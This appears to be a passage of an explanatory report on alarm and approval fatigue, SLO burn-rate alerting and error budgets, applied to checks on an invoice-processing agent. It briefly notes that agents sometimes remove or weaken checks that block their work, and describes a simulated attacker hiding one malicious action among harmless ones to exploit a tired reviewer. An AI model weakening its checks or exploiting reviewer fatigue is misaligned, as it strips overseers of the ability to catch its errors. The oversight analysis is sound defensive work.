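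Hospital researchers generally expect more alarms to cause more fatigue, but they lack evidence on how strong the relationship is and don't agree on how to measure fatigue, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023). In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. The survey is too small to rule out a moderate difference, and the nurses whom the alarms bothered most may have left or not replied.

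### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers receive conflict alerts when a computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that, for aircraft between airports, 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of minimum-altitude warnings were unnecessary. If false alarms always led people to ignore true ones, we would expect controllers to have stopped responding to these alerts.

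Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar records around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, or more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off.

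*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, another FAA study, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts. The response count alone is not evidence of neglect, because many of the alerts were very brief and a controller who has already solved the problem has no reason to act again.

Controllers watch the aircraft on radar themselves, so they can usually verify an alert. This agrees with the experiments of Manzey and colleagues, in which people who could verify alarms ignored far fewer. However, the study covered only five facilities, which is too few to detect a moderate relationship. Slightly more than half of the alerts were true, compared with about one in nine of the heart rhythm alarms in San Francisco. The study is good evidence that people can tolerate a check that is wrong about half the time when they know the situation well, but weak evidence about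 a check that is wrong eleven times out of twelve.

Results for drivers are mixed too. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with collision warnings that gave more false alarms, and others in which compliance hardly changed. In its own second experiment, participants ignored both high- and low-reliability warnings. People can therefore ignore even an accurate check, for example if they find it easier to look for themselves.

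### Programmers and security analysts

Static analysis tools look for bugs in source code without running it, and programmers can usually ignore their warnings. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), Al Bessey and colleagues at Coverity, which sold such a tool, wrote that programmers begin to ignore the tool when more than 30% of its reports are false. They also mistake true reports they don't understand for false ones, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aimed to keep false reports below 20%, and usually preferred finding fewer bugs to annoying its customers with more false reports.

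Google sets a stricter limit. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) requires that fewer than 10% of the warnings an analyser shows during code review be "effective false positives", meaning warnings that a developer sees but does nothing useful about. The correct report of a one-cent difference would therefore be a false alarm if developers ignored it, but a mistaken warning that led somebody to improve the code would not.

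Both limits are rules that experienced toolmakers adopted after watching users lose patience. Neither comes from an experiment that varied the share of false reports and measured how programmers reacted. A company that sells a tool also has reason to care more about complaints than about bugs nobody notices. The limits apply to tools that examine code before release, when testing may still catch a missed bug. Reviewers have more reason to spend time on alerts from an invoice check that can stop a wrong figure from being paid.

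Security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's computers for attacks, work with far worse precision. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite measurements at one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. A team that applied Coverity's 30% limit would have to turn its detectors off. Security teams keep them on because missing an attack can cost millions.

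Security analysts don't investigate every alert with equal care. In interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues, cited by Ndichu and colleagues, analysts said their decisions got worse under a steady stream of false alerts. They cope by writing rules that suppress whole groups of alerts, skimming by severity, and trusting the tool's severity scores too much. These habits create blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit. A rule that suppresses everything from one detector has almost the same effect as commenting out a check, although the detector keeps running and the dashboard still looks complete.

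### Approving what an agent does

Many agents ask a person for permission before they run a command or change a file. Each request is a check that the person decides, and most of the requests are harmless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people keep approving prompts and stop paying attention to what they approve. It is a position paper that draws on other studies and does not measure approval rates itself.

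In its 2026 announcement of an automatic approval mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. This figure cannot prove that users are fatigued, though discussions of such prompts often treat it as a sign of fatigue. If 95% of an agent's requests are safe and useful, a perfectly attentive person would approve 95% of them. Measuring fatigue would require knowing what share of the approved requests were harmful, and whether that share rises as a person answers more prompts.

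Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong.

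This could be a sensible way to divide attention, as when a controller watches the radar instead of waiting for the alert. It could also be fatigue, since people who no longer see the prompts can only interrupt what they happen to notice. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations. They also compare different people, and those who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

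Mitchell and colleagues give another reason to doubt that watching an agent is enough. They cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anyone who watches an agent this way depends even more on the checks.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, calculates what approval fatigue would do if it worked in a particular way. The study is a simulation and no person reviewed anything in it. A program gave each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the ambiguous ones. It ran actions with a score below a threshold and escalated the rest to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of stopping a dangerous action after $\ell$ reviews was

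$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\cdot\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

The reviewer makes no mistakes for the first $C$ reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. Turan lowered the threshold step by step, so that the program escalated more actions, and counted the dangerous actions that got through.

| Reviews before the reviewer tires ($C$) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
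|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action to the reviewer is worse than escalating about two thirds of them, because reviewing harmless actions leaves less attention for dangerous ones. Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. If the program escalates 88% of the harmless actions, the tired reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If it escalates only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and stops it.

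Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed formula. Nobody fitted the 2% decline or the 20% floor to real people. Unlike a real reviewer, the simulated one makes no mistakes when fresh and never recovers after a break. It also tires equally fast whether the escalated actions are dangerous or harmless, while the participants in the alarm experiments responded to how often the alarms were true. Hiring a second reviewer would help if the problem is fatigue, but both reviewers would learn to distrust a check that is usually wrong.

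The formula is still useful for working out how much fatigue could matter. In the earlier example with all 60 checks, the invoice agent raised 180 real alarms and about 6,000 false ones a month, or about 290 alarms a working day. If one reviewer handled them all, stayed reliable for the first 50 each day and then tired as in Turan's formula, they would catch only 39% of the real errors, about 70 a month. If the company removed its noisiest checks to get down to 50 alarms a day, the reviewer would catch more errors as long as the remaining checks flagged more than 70 of the 180 real errors.

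If reviewers do not tire this way, removing those checks would only let more errors through, so the company needs to measure its own reviewers. It can add copies of invoices with known errors to the queue, block payment on them, and compare how many the reviewers catch early and late in the day. A few hundred planted invoices over several months would be enough to detect a decline as steep as Turan's.

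### Checks that people switch off

No one appears to have published a count of how often teams disable the checks on their agents. The claim that they do so when a deadline approaches rests on anecdote and comparisons with other fields.

The closest evidence on time pressure is Anthropic's figures on sessions without approval. They show that many people choose to run a coding agent without being asked for permission, but they don't cover people's reasons or whether they faced deadlines. The choice may also be safe, for example if the agent works on a copy of the files. Mitchell and colleagues quote one person who found that approving an agent's work makes the loop "stultifying" and another who had to "babysit the outputs". These are anecdotes, and they describe boredom more than time pressure.

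Evidence from other fields that people switch off alarms is stronger than evidence about the conditions that lead them to do it. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which nurses ignored alarms or turned them off inappropriately, in units where 86% to 99.5% of alarms were false. Security analysts suppress groups of alerts. Neither finding separates the effect of false alarms from that of a heavy workload. Manzey and colleagues varied the workload in their experiments and found that it affected how people responded to alarms, but participants could not switch the alarms off.

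Some anecdotes point the other way. Hoare's customers refused an option to switch off their bounds checks, although he told the story to argue for keeping checks on, and bounds checks are almost never wrong. A check's accuracy may matter more than the deadline. If a check stops several dozen correct invoices on the day of the payment run, the engineer has a good reason to get around it, but she would have much less reason if it had been right the last ten times.

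Agents themselves also sometimes remove or weaken a check that blocks their work.

The invoice company can find out whether deadlines lead people to turn off checks by giving every check a switch that records who turned it off, when and why. After six months, it can compare the last two working days before each payment run with the rest of the month. If people turn off checks mostly in those two days, the company should have a second person on duty then to handle held invoices. If they turn off checks throughout the month, and mostly the same few, the cause is more likely the checks themselves.

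## Setting strictness with service-level objectives and error budgets

When the engineer commented out the date rule, she was deciding under time pressure how many errors the company could accept. Teams that run large online services decide this in advance by setting a service-level objective (SLO), a target share of good events over a period, such as 99.9% of requests answered correctly in 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error budget, the share of bad events the objective allows. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's workbook on running such services, recommends alerting an engineer only when failures use up a large part of this budget.

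A 99.5% objective on 10,000 invoices a month allows 50 bad ones. If 30 go wrong in one afternoon, someone needs to act that night, but not if the 30 are spread over the month.

### Burn rates

The burn rate measures how fast failures use up the budget:

$$\text{burn rate} = \frac{\text{error rate}}{1-\text{SLO}}$$

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. At a burn rate of 10, a 30-day budget lasts three days. If the burn rate stays at $B$ for a window of length $w$ in a period of length $T$, failures use up a fraction $Bw/T$ of the budget.

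Google judges an alert by its precision, its recall, how quickly it detects a problem, and its reset time (how long it keeps firing after the problem ends). Precision and recall are measured against events that threaten the error budget, so an alert about a single real but harmless failure lowers precision. The chapter tries several alerting rules on a service with a 99.9% objective and finds a weakness in each.

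| The alert fires when … | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The error rate over 10 minutes reaches 0.1% | It can fire 144 times a day while the service still meets its objective |
| The error rate over 36 hours exceeds 0.1% | It can keep firing for 36 hours after an outage |
| The error rate stays above 0.1% for an hour | A total outage uses 140% of the monthly budget before anyone hears of it |
| The burn rate over an hour exceeds 36 | A burn rate of 35 empties the budget in 20.5 hours without an alert |

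The recommended method combines several burn rates and checks each over a long and a short window. The fastest alert fires when the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes. An hour at that rate uses 2% of a 30-day budget, so the long window filters out trivial problems. The short window confirms that the problem is still happening and lets the alert stop about five minutes after the errors do. Slower alerts catch smaller, longer-lasting problems. Fast alerts page an engineer, while slow ones open a ticket for the next working day.

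*Burn rate alerts*, from the documentation for Splunk's commercial monitoring product, uses the same windows and thresholds. These values are starting points, and Google's *How to alert on SLOs* notes that no rule can be perfect on all four measures.

### Fourteen invoices an hour

Suppose for now that the company learns immediately when an invoice goes wrong. Its 10,000 invoices arrive around the clock, about 14 an hour.

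| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Error rate | Invoices in the long window | Errors needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 7.2% | 14 | 1 or 2 | Page |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 3% | 83 | 3 | Page |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 1.5% | 333 | 5 or 6 | Ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 6 | Ticket |

The one-hour alert fires when the error rate exceeds 7.2%. One error in 14 invoices is 7.1%, but one in 13 is 7.7%, so a single error pages an engineer in a slightly quiet hour. This happens because the budget is only 50 invoices, and 2% of that is one invoice. If errors and invoices arrive at random, the company would get about 20 pages in a month with exactly 50 errors, even though it met its objective.

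One of several remedies Google suggests for services with little traffic is to add artificial traffic, though it warns that this can hide real problems. The company with the invoice pipeline could send 100 old invoices with known answers through it every hour, so that one real error would no longer set off the alert. But if a supplier's new layout then broke 5 of the 14 real invoices, the error rate would be only 5 in 114, or 4.4%, and nobody would get a page.

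Another option is to combine services that are likely to fail together. If the company pooled its invoices with 200 expense claims an hour handled by the same model, a failure of that model would show clearly. But if only the invoice agent failed, even on every invoice, the error rate would be 14 in 214, or 6.5%, and the alert would not fire.

A company can also change the service so that one failure does less harm, for example by holding a doubtful invoice for a person to review. Or it can lower the objective or lengthen the window. The simplest choice for the invoice company is to drop the one-hour alert and page on the six-hour one. Under the same assumptions, pages would fall from about 20 a month to about three. The company would learn of a serious failure only slightly later, because three failed invoices in a row would still trigger a page after about 13 minutes.

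Low objectives cause the opposite problem. If the agent only had to get 90% of invoices right, a total failure would have a burn rate of 10, so an alert set at 14.4 could never fire. Teams whose agents still have high failure rates have to choose their own thresholds.

### One budget for false halts and one for missed errors

A check can also wrongly hold a valid invoice. The company should budget for these false halts separately from missed errors, because with a single budget it could not tell which problem it had. It could use the 50 bad invoices as its budget for missed errors and allow its checks to hold 1% of valid invoices, about 100 a month.

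If only the false-halt budget runs out, some checks are too strict or wrong. If only the missed-error budget runs out, the company needs stricter checks or more of them. If both run out, moving the thresholds will not help, and the company needs a better model or checks that separate good invoices from bad ones more accurately.

The budget also gives the engineer on the evening of the payment run a better option than commenting out a rule. When the false-halt budget is used up, she can follow a written policy to switch the check with the most false halts per real error to a warning, record the change, and repair the check the next day. According to Google's template for such a policy, *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), its purpose is not to punish teams for missing an objective.

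Separate alert settings for each of the 60 checks would be hard to maintain. Google advises against setting alerts individually for 100 request types and instead sorts requests into five classes by importance. The company could sort its 60 checks into three classes, for harmless fields, figures it can still correct, and actions it cannot undo.

### Auditing invoices that passed

The company learns about false halts when people review the held invoices. To estimate missed errors, it can draw a random sample of the invoices that passed and compare each one with the page.

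Suppose 20 wrong invoices a month get through, a rate of 0.2% against a budget of 0.5%. If an audit of 600 invoices found no errors, the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.5%. But an audit of that size would find at least one error about 70% of the time, leaving it unclear whether the rate was within budget. Reliably confirming that it was would take an audit of about 2,000 invoices. At $6 each, that is $12,000, twice the $6,000 that 20 errors cost at $300 each.

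A smaller audit can still detect a sudden rise in errors. Checking 200 invoices a month costs $1,200. If the error rate rose to 2%, the audit would find at least one error 98% of the time, and four on average. At the normal rate it would find no errors about two thirds of the time, so several errors in one month would be a good reason to investigate.

The company can audit a larger share of the invoices where errors are likely, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google engineers choose a varied sample of incidents for people to label, and use those labels to correct cheaper automatic ones. Suppose 1,000 of the company's invoices come from new suppliers and 9,000 from familiar ones, and an audit of 100 from each group finds two errors among the new suppliers' invoices and none among the rest. The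 raw error rate is 1%, but the estimate for all invoices is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. That estimate is still rough, because finding no errors in 100 invoices from familiar suppliers is compatible with an error rate of up to 3% for that group.

Using a model as the auditor would be cheaper but could undercount the wrong invoices. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses an experiment in which GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans for rearranging blocks. An auditor that missed errors at that rate would find only about three of the 20 wrong invoices. Newer models may do much better, but the company has to compare the model's judgments with human labels before trusting its count.

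### From logging to blocking

Suppose the company adds a duplicate check that flags an invoice if the same supplier billed the same amount in the previous 35 days. The checks that already block invoices cause about 70 false halts a month, out of the 100 allowed.

The company first runs the check on three months of old invoices. It then runs the check on new invoices in logging mode, which only records failures, and reviewers label every alarm. In the next stage, a failure triggers a warning that a reviewer sees before the payment run, but the invoice still moves forward. In the last stage, the check holds a failing invoice until somebody decides what to do with it. The figures below are invented.

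| Stage | Alarms a month | Real duplicates | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging, original rule | 80 | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Logging, corrected rule | 30 | 19 | 11 | 63% |
| Warning, corrected rule | 32 | 20 | 12 | 63% |

Most of the first false alarms are rent and software subscriptions, which cost the same every month, so the corrected rule also compares billing periods. The earlier comparison of costs already justified acting on the original rule, since a duplicate costs far more than a look at an invoice. But its 60 false halts would have raised the total from 70 to 130, over the budget. The corrected rule raised 12 false alarms in a month, which brings the total to about 82. Twelve could be luck, but even if the true average were 20, the total would be 90, still within the budget, so the company can let the check block.

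If the check had used too much of the budget, the company could still have let it block invoices by switching a less useful check back to warning. For example, it should switch a check that holds 30 good invoices for each error it catches to warning so that one that holds 12 good invoices for every 20 duplicates it catches can block.

*SLO Burn-Rate Alerting Playbook (Multi-Window, Multi-Burn)*, an anonymous operations guide, recommends a similar sequence for new alert rules. The team tests the rules on the last 30 to 90 days of data, spends a week sending notices that page nobody, measures precision and recall, and only then turns on paging. The advice is sensible, but the guide gives no evidence that this sequence works better than others. The invoice company would also learn little in a week, because the corrected rule would raise only about seven alarms.

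### Starting again after a model update

A new model can change how often each check is right, so the company should measure precision again before switching to it. The company can run the new model in shadow mode, where the model processes the same invoices as the old one but the program discards its results. The checks on these results only log, while the program keeps using the old model and its blocking checks to process the invoices.

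The company should record the new model's first output separately from the final result. In the experiment with blocks, 40 of GPT-4's 100 first plans were valid, and 88 were valid after it revised the ones a checking program rejected. If the company recorded only the final result, it could miss that a new model needed far more retries.

Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, a preview software package for operating agents, includes an example of a staged release. The new version runs in shadow mode for an hour, then handles 5% of real traffic for two hours, 25% for four hours, and finally all of it. The software reverts to the old version if the burn rate exceeds 5 or the agent breaks any policy.

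Those durations would be too short for the invoice company. At 14 invoices an hour, the new model would process about 14 invoices in shadow mode and then about 15 real ones before taking over. A model that got one invoice in ten wrong would have a 20% chance of handling all 15 correctly. The company should therefore base the length of each stage on the number of invoices, perhaps 1,000 in shadow mode, which would take three days.

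After the shadow run, checks that are still accurate can return to blocking immediately, and the others start again at logging or warning. The rule that every payment needs an approved purchase order should block from the new model's first real invoice, because the rule's accuracy does not depend on how the model writes.

### Tying autonomy to the remaining budget

Several authors now propose using the error budget to decide how much an agent may do without a person. In Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, the budget covers an agent's decisions:

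$$B = (1-\text{SLO})\times N_{\text{decisions}}$$

Hallucinated actions, policy breaches and cost overruns all use up the error budget $B$. The agent's autonomy at any time is a non-decreasing function of the remaining budget. The organization expands the agent's freedom while the budget is healthy, sends more decisions to people as it shrinks, and stops expanding the agent's freedom when it runs out.

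The invoice company might let the agent pay invoices up to $5,000 without approval, lower the limit to $1,000 when half the missed-error budget is used up, and require approval for every payment once the budget runs out.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which is about software development, defines a wider "Agentic Autonomy Budget" with limits on money, risk and human attention. Its formula for choosing a plan takes the plan's expected value and subtracts weighted terms for cost, expected losses from failure and human time. The paper describes the formula as conceptual, and a company would have to choose the weights itself.

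I found no test of either proposal.

In three studies, Telukunta and colleagues classified 62 public agent failures, 22 software tools and 35 company deployments. They did not measure the effect of changing an agent's autonomy as its error budget shrinks, and they name controlled simulation as a next step. Microsoft's package can already stop an agent when the agent's error budget runs out, but its documentation reports only that the software passes its own tests, with no results from companies that use it.

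Google comes closest to using the idea in practice. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe agents that respond to incidents in Google's production systems. Before an agent acts, a safety system assesses the risk, taking into account the error budget, any active incidents and the time of day. If the risk is too high, the system withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and asks an engineer to approve the action. The error budget is for the service the agent is repairing and does not measure the agent's own mistakes. The paper reports faster repairs with some of Google's AI tools, but those figures are for tools that help engineers investigate. It doesn't show whether withdrawing permission prevents harm.

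This might not always help. Lowering the payment limit might send 3,000 more invoices a month to reviewers, about 140 each working day, and tired reviewers may approve bad payments. The budget would also recover once people handled the difficult invoices, so the company could raise the limit again without having fixed anything.

The company could test the idea by randomly assigning half its suppliers to a fixed payment limit and half to one that changes with the error budget. If the fixed limit let through ten wrong invoices a month and the changing one let through five, the company would need about five months to detect the difference reliably.

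### Quality that takes weeks to measure

Burn-rate alerts work well for web services because a server detects a failed request immediately. An invoice with the wrong amount, however, looks like a success until a supplier complains or an audit finds the error. *AgentSLA* (2025), which proposes a language for writing service agreements for agents, notes that there is no agreed definition of agent quality.

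The company can therefore use fast alerts only for held invoices, exhausted retries and rejected payments, which it can count by the hour. It can count missed errors only by the month. A jump in held invoices is worth paging someone about whether the alarms are true or false, because either the model or a check has probably changed. If a corrupted list made a check reject every invoice, the company would use its whole monthly allowance of 100 false halts in about seven hours.

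Complaints can reveal some of the failures that checks miss. Google's Detectr groups customers' posts and support tickets to find outages that ordinary monitoring misses. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it was the first to flag many of them. Three suppliers reporting wrong payments in one day would be a similar signal, although the payments would already have gone out.

### Errors that should have no budget

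An error budget counts every failure equally, so a payment to a criminal's bank account would use no more of it than a misread total. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat safety as a hard constraint and leave it out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look good on average. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes a malformed tool call, which the agent can recover from, from an unauthorized disclosure, which is a failure whatever the final answer.

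Microsoft's package sets a 100% target for policy compliance. Calculating the burn rate at that target would require dividing by zero, so a single violation has to trigger the response. Measurement can't confirm that the target has been met. If the company processed 10,000 invoices without a payment to an unapproved account, the true rate of such payments could still be as high as three a month.

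The company therefore has to prevent these errors. Samani and Atkeson recommend a mechanism that somebody has verified independently of the model. For example, the payment system could refuse to pay into any bank account that a person has not approved, whatever the agent requests. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) describes how Google's engineers added STAMP to their existing use of SLOs and error budgets. STAMP is a method for analysing how a system's controls can fail to prevent an accident.

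A rule that allows no missed errors still needs a budget for false halts. If 40 suppliers change banks in a month, the bank-account rule will raise 40 false alarms. The company should plan for 40 phone calls and not count those alarms against the 100 false halts that its other checks share. Otherwise, the rule would be among the first to look not worth keeping, even though it protects the most money.
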